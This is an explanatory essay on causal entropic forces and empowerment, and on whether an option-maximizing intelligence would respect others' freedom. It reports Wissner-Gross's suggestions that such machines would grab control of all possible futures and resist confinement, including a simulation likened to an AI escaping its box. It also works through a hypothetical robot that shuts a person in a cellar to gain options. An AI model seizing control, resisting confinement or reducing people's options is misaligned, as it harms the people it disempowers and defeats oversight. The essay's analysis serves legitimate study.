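# Intelligence as maximizing future freedom of action, and whether it implies respect for the freedom of others

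## The claim that intelligence seeks freedom, and the question it raises

In 2013 Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Cameron Freer, a mathematician then at the University of Hawaii, proposed that intelligent behaviour arises from a drive to keep as many futures open as possible. On their account, standing upright, picking up a tool and helping a partner all leave an agent with more options. Wissner-Gross later concluded from this that machines with such a drive would have good reason to treat human beings well. That conclusion needs a separate argument, because an agent can widen its options by helping others or by taking things they could have used, and a drive to keep options open does not by itself determine which it will do.

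Wissner-Gross and Freer first presented the proposal to the American Physical Society on 28 February 2012, in a twelve-minute talk titled *A Thermodynamic Model for Behavioral Intelligence*. In the abstract, they offered a "simple, but general" physical model of intelligent behaviour. *Physical Review Letters* published their full paper, *Causal Entropic Forces*, on 19 April 2013. They define a force that pushes a system towards more varied futures, and they simulate its effect on a few mechanical systems, including two puzzles that imitate tests of tool use and cooperation in animals.

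In an interview published the same day, Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*, Wissner-Gross called the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence". Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute found the paper provocative and "not science as usual", but an honest attempt at big questions. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who evolves artificial intelligence in simulations, wanted to understand the mechanism better and had reservations, which he thought might stem from differences in jargon. That November, Wissner-Gross presented the work to a general audience in a talk at TEDxBeaconStreet, an independent event. TED's editors later featured the talk, *A new equation for intelligence* (2013). He then wrote two short essays for the website Edge.

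Physicists and computer scientists still work with related ideas. One is empowerment, which measures in bits how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) discusses empowerment as a general notion of "optionality and control".

### Agents, paths and bits

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot, or a program. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. A path is one possible sequence of future states.

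A cleaning robot in a small house can stay in the hall or go from there to the kitchen, the study or the cellar. From the kitchen or the study, it can stay or return to the hall. The cellar door locks behind it, so it can't leave the cellar. Looking one step ahead, the robot has four possible paths from the hall, two from the kitchen and one from the cellar. Looking two steps ahead, it has nine, six and one. A robot that always moves to the place with the most remaining paths will go to the hall, stay there and never enter the cellar.

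The time horizon is how far ahead one counts, and changing it can reverse the ranking. Suppose the house also has a tunnel that allows a single move at each step and then comes out on a town square. A robot that looks one step ahead avoids the tunnel, while one that looks far enough ahead to include the square goes through it. In the talk (the transcript is Amara's *A new equation for intelligence*), Wissner-Gross uses a similar tunnel to explain how an agent without a goal could come to act as if it had one. He says the agent accepts a bottleneck now to reach many different objectives later, much as an investor ties up money to be richer in the long run.

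Counting paths treats them all alike, which is crude when some are far more probable than others. Entropy corrects for this. If the possible futures have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Four equally likely futures have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to single out any one of them. Eight have 3 bits, and a single certain future has 0. If one of four futures has a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits, because the outcome is nearly certain. Wissner-Gross and Freer apply a formula of this form to whole paths and call the result causal path entropy. *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence*, a brief notice in Physics Today (2013), explained the quantity as the number of arrangements a system could pass through on its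 way to possible future states. That is a fair description as long as the paths are about equally likely.

Computer scientists would usually describe the robot's house as a Markov decision process. This model consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the aim is usually to find a policy that gives the agent as much reward as possible over time.

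Many definitions of intelligence start from reward. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) summarizes one by the computer scientists Legg and Hutter, which measures an agent's intelligence by the reward it can expect across all computable environments, with a weight for each environment. Wissner-Gross and Freer leave reward out. Wissner-Gross told Live Science that their software needs no explicit goal, "unlike essentially any other" artificial intelligence. The two approaches can lead to opposite behavior in the little house. If the only reward is in the cellar, the best policy for collecting it is to walk downstairs and stay there for good, whereas the option-keeping robot never stays in the cellar.

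### What Wissner-Gross and Freer have claimed about other agents

Wissner-Gross and Freer's paper is mostly physics, but they suggest that, from a Darwinian perspective, option-seeking agents might be viewed as "competing to consume future histories", in the way that biological replicators compete for material resources. The comparison implies scarcity, or at least rivalry. Yet the paper also includes the simulation in which two discs, each separately pushed towards more varied futures, cooperate to pull an object within reach of both.

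Wissner-Gross put the competitive side more bluntly in a 2013 io9 interview, *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*. He suggested that intelligence may emerge from the effort to take control of the world, or more exactly of "all possible futures". This would reverse the usual story, in which a machine first becomes very intelligent and then decides to take over. He also expected such machines to resist confinement, since it would remove almost all their options. In an early version of the balancing experiment, with an agent on a pogo stick, the software found a pattern of pushes that broke the simulation, and he likened this to an AI trying to get out of its box.

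When the interviewer asked how friendly such a superintelligence would be, he answered that "we don't yet have a universal answer to that". He offered automated finance as a partial model. Trading programs compete with each other for scarce resources, and at high frequencies they are now largely indifferent to the human economy, because events on human time scales hardly affect their success. But he denied that such competition is inevitable. Cooperation should emerge by itself if it gives agents more future possibilities, which depends on the details of the system.

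By the time of the talk, the idea that intelligence may follow from taking control, rather than lead to it, had become one of his main conclusions. In Amara's transcript, he says general intelligence may emerge from "control-grabbing". He closes by recommending that we view intelligence as a process that maximizes future freedom of action and avoids constraints in its own future, but he does not address the constraints on anyone else.

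The essay *Engines Of Freedom*, on Edge, has a different tone. Freedom-seeking machines, Wissner-Gross now writes, "should have great empathy for humans". He gives three arguments:

1. Some of the machines' goals will require collaboration with people, and machines that understand human feelings will collaborate better.
2. Destructive acts tend to be hard to reverse, so they reduce future freedom of action, and an intelligent machine will avoid them.
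3. By treating humans well, a machine can rationally raise the probability that it lives in a universe where intelligences higher than itself will treat it well in turn. He addresses this argument to "even the most selfish" of machines, and says that many supporters of animal rights have already recognized the point.

Between the second and the third, he proposes that designers consider, for safety, making machines that maximize humanity's future freedom of action instead of their own. He thinks this would reproduce Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a by-product.

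When the essay returns to finance, Wissner-Gross suggests that wealth is arguably just a measure of freedom, and that markets tend to move wealth from less intelligent traders to more intelligent ones. If both are true, markets also tend to move freedom from the less intelligent to the more intelligent. He seems to see the problem with this, since he goes on to discuss licences for advanced AI, a central ability to cut such systems off from the outside world, and progressive "intelligence taxes" to prevent a divide between humans and machines.

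These statements don't strictly contradict one another. A machine could try to control every future open to it and still be kind to people, if kindness is a good way of keeping futures open. Whether it is depends partly on what kind of claim we take "intelligence maximizes future freedom of action" to be.

### A definition, a prediction or a design

Sometimes Wissner-Gross writes as if he were defining intelligence. In the other Edge essay, *Intelligence As a Property*, he compares the task to physicists' attempts to say what distinguishes living matter, and urges scientists to stop treating intelligence as a static property. He sees upright walking, tool use and cooperation as side effects of a process that maximizes freedom and exists only over a stretch of time, so that no snapshot of a brain or a machine could reveal it. People can judge a definition by how well it fits and how useful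 it is, and this one has rivals. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* starts from a system's ability to make some futures, particularly improbable ones, more likely than they would be if it were passive. A chess program that forces checkmate does well by that standard even though it steers the game into a position where no moves remain.

Taken as a prediction, the claim is that systems we already call intelligent on other grounds will turn out to keep their options open, whatever their designers or evolution equipped them to do. In the interview with io9, Wissner-Gross comes close to this when he speculates that an AI which repeatedly improves itself might settle on maximizing its future possibilities. The thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, suggests something similar for a different reason. The prediction may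 also be only partly right. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), which develops the idea further, holds that a drive towards varied futures reproduces the goal-directed behaviour of complex organisms only under the constraint that the organism continues to exist as something distinct from its surroundings.

An engineer can also use the claim as a design, without holding any view on what intelligence is. She can write a program that estimates how many futures each action leaves open and then takes the action that leaves the most. Wissner-Gross and Freer did this with their software, Entropica. By April 2013, according to Live Science, a company Wissner-Gross had founded was exploring uses in robotics, economics and defence.

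Whether the claim is a definition, a prediction or a design affects how much assurance it gives that machines will behave well. If freedom-seeking is part of the definition of intelligence and turns out to exclude harming people, then a machine that harms people in pursuit of a narrow goal doesn't count as intelligent, but it still harms them. The prediction, if true, would cover advanced machines in general, including those whose builders never thought about options, while the design covers only machines whose builders adopt it. When Wissner-Gross writes on Edge that destructive behaviour would be "highly unintelligent", he could be commenting on the meaning of the word or predicting how machines will behave, and only the prediction could reassure people who have to live alongside them.

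### Protection and respect

Suppose a person lives in the robot's house and holds the only key to a workshop. The robot can reach eight different futures while the person is free to walk about and unlock the workshop, but only four if the person is shut in the cellar. So a robot that maximizes its own options will leave the person free, and may also try to keep the cellar door from closing on them.

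Now the robot gets a copy of the key. It no longer needs the person to open anything, and the person sometimes blocks the doorway. The robot can reach six futures when the person is free to move around and eight when the person is shut in the cellar, so the same objective now gives it a reason to shut the person in.

In the first situation the robot gives the person *protection*, which means keeping another agent's options open because doing so serves one's own. *Respect* is stronger, because it means keeping another agent's options open even when reducing them would increase one's own. A respectful robot would accept having six options rather than reduce the person's.

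While interests coincide, an outside observer cannot distinguish respect from need. A robot that respects the person and one that merely needs the key behave identically until there is a copy of the key, so we can infer little from good behaviour under mutual need about how an agent will act once the need has gone. Protection can also fail without hostility. An agent with no use for others may stop taking account of them, as Wissner-Gross thought trading programs had done with the slower human economy. This can disempower people, meaning that another agent's actions reduce their influence over their own future, even if nobody intended it.

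The distinction settles much of the question by logic alone. An agent that maximizes only its own options cannot show respect, because respect means passing up an available increase in those options. All three arguments for empathy rest on the machine's own interest (its need for collaborators, its loss from irreversible acts, and its hope of good treatment from something stronger), so they are arguments for protection. How well they protect humans depends on how often a powerful agent would gain by reducing human options, and on whether these considerations would outweigh the gain. The safety proposal instead changes whose options the machine maximizes. A machine that maximizes only humanity's options will give up its own whenever the two conflict, but it does so because its designers chose that objective, and they could have given an equally intelligent machine a different one.

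## How causal entropic forces work, and whether they amount to intelligence

The force that Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed takes its form from a familiar piece of physics. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules can lie in many ways when they are crumpled and in few when they are straight, so random thermal motion tends to crumple them again. Physicists call such a pull an entropic force and write it as

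F = T ∇S.

S is the entropy of the arrangements open to the molecules at a given length of the band, and T is the temperature. ∇S, the gradient of S, gives the direction in which entropy rises fastest and how steeply. The band pulls harder when it is warmer, or when a small change in length would open up many more arrangements.

Wissner-Gross and Freer keep the form of this law, but they count whole paths into the future instead of arrangements at a single moment.

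### From present arrangements to future paths

Their calculation has five steps:

1. Take the system's present state, x(0), which includes the position and momentum of every part, and consider every path x(t) that the system could follow from there up to the time horizon τ.
2. Give each path its probability, Pr(x(t)|x(0)), the chance of that path given that start. Chance enters through the environment, for example through air molecules that jostle the parts, and the probability takes in everything the environment might do before the horizon.
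3. Compute the entropy of these probabilities, S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t). This is the causal path entropy. It has the form of the entropy formula given earlier, with an integral over all paths in place of the sum. Boltzmann's constant, k_B, converts the result into physical units.
4. Do the same for neighbouring starting states and find the direction in which S_c rises fastest, ∇S_c.
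5. Multiply by a number T_c, the causal path temperature, and push the system with the resulting force, F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ).

X is the set of all paths that share a starting state, and X₀ is the set that starts from the present state. The force is "causal" because each path in X₀ is a possible consequence of the system's present state. T_c sets how strong the force is for a given gain in path entropy, and it is not a physical temperature that could be measured with a thermometer. For a given system and environment, T_c and τ are the only numbers left to choose.

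The cleaning robot's house gives a small example of the calculation. Suppose the robot picks at random among the moves open to it and looks two steps ahead. In the hall it has four equally likely moves, which is 2 bits. The second move adds 2 bits if the robot stayed in the hall, 1 bit if it went to the kitchen or the study, and none if it went to the cellar. That averages to 1 bit, so the hall has a path entropy of 3 bits. The same calculation gives 2.5 bits for the kitchen and 0 for the cellar. Because a house has separate rooms instead of a continuous space, the gradient is the difference in path entropy between one room and the next. The push from the kitchen towards the hall is therefore half a bit, and the push away from the cellar door is 3 bits.

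Wissner-Gross and Freer name three cases in which the force vanishes. The first is a world whose dynamics are the same everywhere, such as endless empty space, because every place has the same futures, only shifted. The second is a time horizon of zero, which leaves no futures to compare. The third is a deterministic system in a deterministic environment, because only one path leads out of each state and the entropy is zero everywhere. This third case is awkward for a theory of intelligence. A chess position has many continuations even though the game involves no chance, but the formula counts them only if we treat the players' moves as random. S_c measures how unpredictable the future is, which is the same as how much an agent could choose only when the unpredictability represents the agent's choices.

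To simulate the force, Wissner-Gross and Freer let a source of heat at temperature T_r give random kicks, at short regular intervals, to the parts of the system on which the force acts. The formula then becomes something a computer can estimate:

F_j = −(2T_c/T_r) ∫ f_j(0) Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t).

Here f_j(0) is the first random kick that part j receives on a given path. The computer generates many random futures and averages their first kicks, giving more weight to directions that lead to more diverse futures. It measures that diversity over every moving part, including parts the force doesn't act on, so the force on one object can depend on the possible futures of another.

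A causal entropic force depends on events that have not happened yet, so something has to predict them. In the simulations the software did this, and Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a real agent might do it by sampling possible futures from a learned model of the world. A rubber band pulls back without any prediction, because its molecules respond only to what is hitting them at the moment. A causal entropic force is therefore closer to a decision rule than to a newly discovered force of nature, even though Wissner-Gross and Freer derive it in the language of thermodynamics.

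### A particle, a pole and a tool

In the simplest simulation, the force pushed a single particle to the centre of a two-dimensional box. Wissner-Gross and Freer attribute this to the centre's distance from the walls, which lets random motion take the particle along the greatest variety of paths. Under plain diffusion, the particle's average position would have drifted towards the centre, but its most likely position would have stayed where it started.

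They then simulated a cart on a track with a pole hinged to it, a standard model of walking upright. The pole started out hanging down, and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced, with small irregular movements that reminded them of how people sway when standing. They argue that the cart needs little energy to move the pole from upright to any other angle. According to the news article *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*, the possible futures of a balanced pole include ones in which the cart lets it fall. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but it would always turn in the same direction, so its range of angular momentum would be narrower.

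The tool-use puzzle imitates experiments in which chimpanzees and crows use one object to get another out of a narrow space. A large disc represents the animal, and the force acts only on this disc. The large disc can't fit into a tube that has one small disc inside it and another outside. In the simulation, the large disc knocked the outer disc into the tube, where it hit the inner disc and set it free. The large disc could then push the freed disc around directly, in what Wissner-Gross and Freer call a sort of "play". The fourth simulation was the cooperation puzzle with two discs.

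Interesting behaviour appeared in all these systems when two conditions held. The energy of the forcing, k_B T_c, had to exceed the system's energy scale, which for the cart and pole is the energy needed to lift the hanging pole. The horizon τ also had to be longer than the system's time scale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle under gravity. If the forcing is too weak or the horizon too short, the agent cannot discover the advantage of having the pole upright.

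Wissner-Gross and Freer believe that no simple physical process had previously completed these animal tests. A reader in an online discussion of the paper, *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, argued that almost any program that maximizes some quantity will solve some problems, and that here the researchers could run the simulation, see where the discs ended up, and only then call one a hand, one a tool and one a piece of food. That isn't quite fair to the tool puzzle, which follows the layout of real experiments, but it does reveal a difference between the disc and the crow. The crow wants the food and would lose interest in an empty tube, whereas the disc frees the other disc because a loose disc can move in more ways than a stuck one, and the same would be true of a pebble.

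### Kappen's proof that the force is zero

Hilbert Kappen, a neurophysics researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, raised a more basic problem in *Comment* (2018). Kappen argued that in systems like these the path entropy is the same in every state. If so, it has no gradient and the force is zero.

His derivation is short. Let time pass in small steps, and let the system obey

x_{t+1} = x_t + f(x_t) + ξ_t,

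where f contains all the ordinary physics (gravity, friction, the hinge of the pole) and ξ_t is a random kick drawn from a bell curve with variance ν. Because the next state depends only on the present one, the entropy of a whole path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, each averaged over the places where the system might be by then. The calculation for the robot's house used the same rule. For a bell curve in one dimension, the entropy of a single step is

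s = ½ ln(2πν) + ½.

The entropy doesn't depend on the physics, f, because f moves the centre of the bell curve and the entropy depends only on the curve's width. If the kicks are equally strong everywhere, every step adds the same amount of entropy wherever the system is, so the total is the same for every starting state. In the house, the hall had a higher path entropy than the kitchen because it has more exits, whereas in Kappen's systems every place has, in effect, the same number of exits.

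A balanced pole has no more path entropy than a hanging one, even though the slightest kick can send it either way. Its final angle is harder to predict, but the formula measures the entropy of the entire path. Anyone who knows the starting state, the laws of motion and the whole path can work out every random kick, so the path contains exactly as much uncertainty as the kicks do. Gravity can turn a small kick into a large fall, but the fall adds no further uncertainty once we know the kick.

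Absorbing walls could have changed the result, because paths that hit them would end early. Kappen points out that the behaviour would then come entirely from the walls, and that the collisions in all of Wissner-Gross and Freer's examples are elastic, so things bounce off without losing energy. A path that bounces is the mirror image of one that would have carried straight on, and reflecting a path doesn't change its probability. The argument works because paths include momentum as well as position. A particle that has just bounced is moving away from the wall, which distinguishes its path from that of a particle that never reached the wall.

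Treating time as continuous doesn't help either, because the path entropy diverges as the time steps get shorter. One alternative is relative entropy, which measures how far the system's path probabilities depart from those of a reference system. It does vary with the starting state, so it could produce a force. But that force would depend on the reference system, and Wissner-Gross and Freer never specify one.

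Kappen thinks his objection may not apply to the tool-use and cooperation puzzles. If some of the moving parts are hidden, the visible path no longer reveals every kick, so the entropy can no longer be calculated as a sum over steps and may vary from state to state. He sees no such exception for the particle in the box or the pole. Even for the puzzles, the exception is uncertain, because Wissner-Gross and Freer do not say that anything has to be hidden, and they describe path diversity as measured over all parts of the system.

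The two men do not seem to have published a reply. Kappen's argument looks mathematically sound for the case he describes, where the kicks are equally strong everywhere and the path includes everything. But it doesn't explain why the simulated particle moved to the centre. Most likely, the software responded to something other than the exact entropy in the equation. A program can only estimate a path's probability from a limited number of samples, and obstacles may affect that estimate even when they leave the true entropy unchanged.

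In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702*, Enrique Canessa (2013) says he published Wissner-Gross and Freer's main relations about a decade before they did, in a simpler model of particles that form an elastic body. He lists the two sets of equations side by side. They look alike, but his use the probabilities of states, while Wissner-Gross and Freer's use the probabilities of future paths.

### Other attempts to build the mechanism

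Independent programmers and physicists have tried to implement the idea, and their results depend heavily on how they count futures. A programmer called dyth tried to reproduce the particle in a box from Wissner-Gross and Freer's paper and supplementary material. The program draws random walks from the particle's position and estimates how likely each end point is. dyth reports that it "cannot reproduce the experiment reliably" and that the particle sometimes heads in the opposite direction to the one expected, which dyth attributes to a coding error. The failure is weak evidence against the theory, because the program moves the particle towards the most likely end point, a rule that is not in the original formula.

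Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017) had more success in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*. They simulated up to 800 round agents on a flat surface. The agents had no goal. Each one looked ahead along random hypothetical paths and was moved by its own causal entropic force. When the paths were short compared with the distance between agents, the agents stayed scattered at random. With longer paths, they formed short chains, then a labyrinth, and finally a pattern of cells.

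The agents in Hornischer and colleagues' model don't quite maximize path entropy. The model estimates the probability of each hypothetical path from how widely its positions spread around their average. It treats a wide-ranging path as improbable and gives it a large weight. Another agent in the way reduces a path's spread, so the force pushes towards open space. Kappen's proof doesn't apply to the new measure. An agent that follows this measure seeks room to move, which is close to what most people would mean by keeping options open but isn't what the original equation describes.

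Others replaced the probabilities altogether. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) gives all available future paths the same probability, by analogy with the assumption that every arrangement of the particles in a gas is equally likely. Entropy then reduces to the logarithm of the number of paths, and that number can differ from one state to the next. *AutonomousAgents*, by Fishberg, Wong and Huver, applies the idea to mazes and checkers. At each junction, their maze program runs random simulations for a fixed number of steps and takes the turn that leads to the most "acceptable" outcomes. Somebody has to decide which outcomes are acceptable, and that decision may reintroduce much of the goal that the theory is supposed to do without.

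*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) modifies causal entropic forcing to fix the problem behind Kappen's objection. Its "kicked" version ignores random variation in the future and measures only how much the agent's own first action can change the path. Even if the noise is equally strong everywhere, the effect of a deliberate push varies with the state of the system. A slight touch near the top of a pendulum's swing, for example, can change its whole future path. In a simulation with a weak motor, the kicked version swung a hanging pendulum back and forth for about ten seconds until it reached the top, then held it there with tiny corrections. The method used a time horizon of only half a second and no reward for being upright. Two related measures, one of them empowerment, gave similar results.

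Tiomkin and colleagues deliberately limited the motor's strength, because an agent that can apply any force it likes can push a controllable system into any state with little skill. Their method must also compute how the system will respond to a small action. It starts from known equations of motion, although they think an agent could learn these from data. Within those limits, their result is good evidence that a measure of future influence can produce skilled balancing without a goal.

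In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) found that an option-maximizing agent kept a pole on a cart from falling but swung it from side to side rather than holding it upright. The agent chooses its own probabilities for each action, and at every step it gains more from an action it rarely takes. If the pole tips more than 36 degrees, or the cart reaches the end of its track, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave. A second agent, rewarded simply for staying alive, held the pole nearly upright because that position is farthest from failure.

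The same agent also explored four rooms, each with a small source of food. It visited all four and went straight for the food when its energy ran low, whereas an agent rewarded for food lingered near one source. A simulated four-legged robot, trained with a standard learning algorithm and rewarded only for the diversity of its own actions, learned to stand, walk around and sometimes jump.

Much of the structure in these results comes from the agent's absorbing states and internal states, such as energy, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call critical for interesting behaviour. A designer who ends all action when a pole falls or the agent runs out of energy has given the agent a reason to survive, even without specifying a goal. Unpredictable outcomes also don't necessarily give an agent more options. A gambler in a casino faces unpredictable outcomes, but we wouldn't say that he has more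 options than a person with savings. In one test, the researchers made a room where the agent moved at random whatever it tried to do. The more weight agents gave to unpredictable outcomes, the more time they spent there. Only far-sighted ones learned to keep away, because they couldn't reliably get food from inside the room.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* accepts that a drive towards varied futures is probably more constant across living things than any particular search for reward. It adds that any such agent can't maximize the entropy of everything, including itself, because predicting how varied its futures will be requires an internal mechanism that the agent has to keep in order.

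### Whether intelligence consists in keeping options open

Suppose one of the repaired versions works perfectly, so that we can build machines that keep as many futures open as physics allows. Would that make the machines intelligent?

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that causal entropic forces did not amount to intelligence. In *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything*, a May 2013 New Yorker article, they pointed out that apes prefer grapes to cucumbers, and that an ape offered both takes the grapes instead of waiting forever to keep the choice open. People who marry deliberately give up options, and this doesn't make them stupid. Marcus and Davis also saw no results beyond a handful of toy problems, and wanted evidence that the method could compete with the best existing artificial intelligence before taking it seriously.

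A defender could answer that an ape has to eat to have any future, and that a marriage may open more paths than it closes. Both replies have some merit, but neither explains why the ape takes the grapes when cucumbers would also keep it alive. The defender could also adjust the time horizon and the way of counting futures until each sensible choice comes out with the most. But then we would be relying on our own judgement of what is intelligent to decide how to count, and we could no longer use the theory to work out which choices are sensible.

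Wissner-Gross and Freer's own example from computer games has a similar weakness. Their introduction cites programs that had begun to beat human players at Go and attributes this success to maximizing the number of accessible future game states. Programs of that generation did play out many random continuations, but they used them to estimate how often each move led to a win. A move that kept many continuations open would score zero if all of them ended in losses.

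The main rival is Legg and Hutter's definition by expected reward. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which includes a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program, but the definition is still clear that an intelligent agent finds out what its situation rewards and gets it.

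The robot's house shows how much this differs from keeping options open. Suppose there are four versions of the house, with a reward in the hall, the kitchen, the study or the cellar. The option-keeping robot stays in the hall in all four versions because the reward plays no part in its decisions, so it succeeds only when the reward is in the hall. A robot that notices where the reward is and goes there will succeed in all four.

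But suppose neither robot knows yet where the reward will be, and somebody is about to announce it. The hall is now the best place to wait, since every room is one step away. From the kitchen a robot can reach only two of the four places in one step, and from the cellar only one. Keeping options open is good preparation for an unknown goal. But an intelligent agent also has to recognize when to stop waiting and choose one of its options, and a theory based only on keeping options open doesn't account for that ability.

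Evidence that options and competence go together comes from *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, in which Franziska Brändle and colleagues (2023) studied 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with four elements and combine them to discover up to 720 objects. They tried combinations that were likely to work, but they also favoured objects that they could use to make many others. This preference disappeared in a version of the game without meaningful names for the objects, so it seems to depend on what people already know about the world, such as the uses of water and fire.

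That is evidence that option-seeking plays a part in intelligent human behaviour, but it was one influence among others, and the game suits it unusually well. Players progress in Little Alchemy 2 by discovering more objects, so a player who wants to do well and a player who wants more possibilities will often make the same move. The experiment can't show that people would keep their options open when doing so got in the way of what they wanted.

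Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2025) did something similar for machines in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. Their method uses the text of an agent's interactions to estimate how much information its actions carry into later states of its environment. In language games and realistic web browsing, agents with higher estimates tended to perform better on tasks. They propose the measure for testing agents without designing a separate goal for each test.

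The correlation fits the claim that intelligence maximizes options, but it could also arise because capable agents' actions have clearer effects on the world, whatever their goals. A good locksmith can open more doors than a bad one, even if opening as many doors as possible was never the goal. Song and colleagues measured how much influence the agents had, which doesn't show whether the agents wanted it. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to give capable agents tasks that end in fewer options, such as locking themselves out of an account or handing over control, and see whether they resist.

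The evidence suggests that intelligent agents are usually good at keeping their options open, often have reason to do so, and may in some cases even enjoy it. But an agent can keep its options open without achieving anything, and it can show great intelligence in giving them up for something better. Maximizing future freedom therefore fails as a definition of intelligence in anything like the word's usual sense. It is still viable as a way to design agents, in versions that measure something other than the original path entropy.

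Because this definition of intelligence fails, we can't infer from a machine's intelligence that it cares about its future freedom of action. That weakens both Wissner-Gross's reassurance about how intelligent machines would treat others and his darker suggestion that intelligence arises from taking control of all possible futures. A highly intelligent machine might have a goal that it can complete once and for all, and it could accept any loss of options afterwards. His arguments for empathy rely on what a machine stands to lose, so they would be weaker for such a machine. A machine could also be intelligent without seizing control, unless its goals gave it a separate reason to do so.

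Because intelligence is not the same as maximizing one's own options, an intelligent agent can also respect others, which an agent that did only that could not. If the two were the same, a person who kept a promise to their own disadvantage, or who gave a rival a fair chance, would be less intelligent for it. Legg and Hutter's definition avoids this conflict because an agent's goals can include other people's freedom.

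## Whose options each measure counts

Suppose two agents, A and B, share a house, and A acts to keep as many futures open as it can. Whether A has a reason to leave B free depends on how A counts futures. Causal path entropy measures the variety of everything that might happen to a system. Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect what it later observes. POWER measures how well an agent could do on average at many different goals. When A is alone in a predictable world, these measures mostly rank the same places highly. When B is there too, the rankings can differ, because B's movements add variety to what happens in the house and also get in A's way.

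### Empowerment as a line of communication

In the 2005 paper *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire looked for one quantity that could guide any animal or robot, whatever its body. They noticed that a bacterium has more options when there is more sugar nearby, as does a chimpanzee with a higher rank in its group or a person with more money in the bank. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that a player with more available moves usually does better.

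Counting actions is too crude, however. Two actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different days. Klyubin and colleagues therefore turned to the theory of communication, in which the capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry. They treat an agent's actions as the message it sends, its later sensor readings as the message it receives, and the world in between as a noisy line. Empowerment is the capacity of that line:

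E = max I(aⁿ; o_{t+n}).

Here aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, and o_{t+n} is what the agent observes when the sequence ends. I is the mutual information, the average number of bits the observation provides about the actions. The maximum is taken over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. Empowerment therefore depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does, so an agent that stays still can have high empowerment.

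Mutual information is the difference between two entropies:

I(a; o) = H(o) − H(o|a).

H(o) is the variety of possible observations, and H(o|a) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, under this formula, an agent scores well if it can bring about many different futures and each of its actions has a predictable outcome. Someone who can only roll a fair die faces six possible results, an entropy of about 2.6 bits. But her empowerment over the number is zero, because knowing that she rolled the die doesn't reduce our uncertainty about how it landed.

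In a world without chance, there is nothing to subtract, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani show this in *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the field, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) includes a recent version of the proof. Salge and colleagues give the example of a maze of 100 squares in which the agent can step in four directions or stay put. Over five steps, its empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the worst square, from which it can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the best, from which it can reach 46.

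In the cleaning robot's house, one-step empowerment is 2 bits in the hall, 1 bit in the kitchen and 0 in the cellar. In two steps, the robot can reach all four rooms from either the hall or the kitchen, so two-step empowerment is 2 bits in both. Path entropy is still higher in the hall, at 3 bits compared with 2.5 in the kitchen, because it depends on the routes as well as on where they end.

If the horizon is long enough for an agent to reach any place from any other, every place has the same empowerment and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". A very short horizon can also hide differences. With a horizon of one step, a prisoner who can take one step in any direction before reaching a wall scores as high as someone in an open field.

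Empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any effect of this, directly or indirectly, the ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. They defined empowerment this way so that an agent could work out its own score without a "god's eye view" of the world.

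Salge and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent moves around a grid with a box in the middle, and its empowerment depends on whether it can push and see the box. If it can do both, its empowerment is highest near the box, because it can end up in the same square with the box in different places. If it can push the box but not see it, every square has the same empowerment. If the box won't move, squares near it have lower empowerment than the rest, because it blocks the agent's way.

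If B takes the place of the box, B's presence raises A's empowerment when A can push B around and observe the result, and lowers it when B resists. If A affects B without observing the effect, what happens to B doesn't count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of what to count explicit through a "sensor" in the equations, which selects the parts of the world's state that the agent seeks to control. A modeller can include B's position or leave it out. Including it makes B something for A to control, but gives no weight to B's own control.

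### Separating influence from chance

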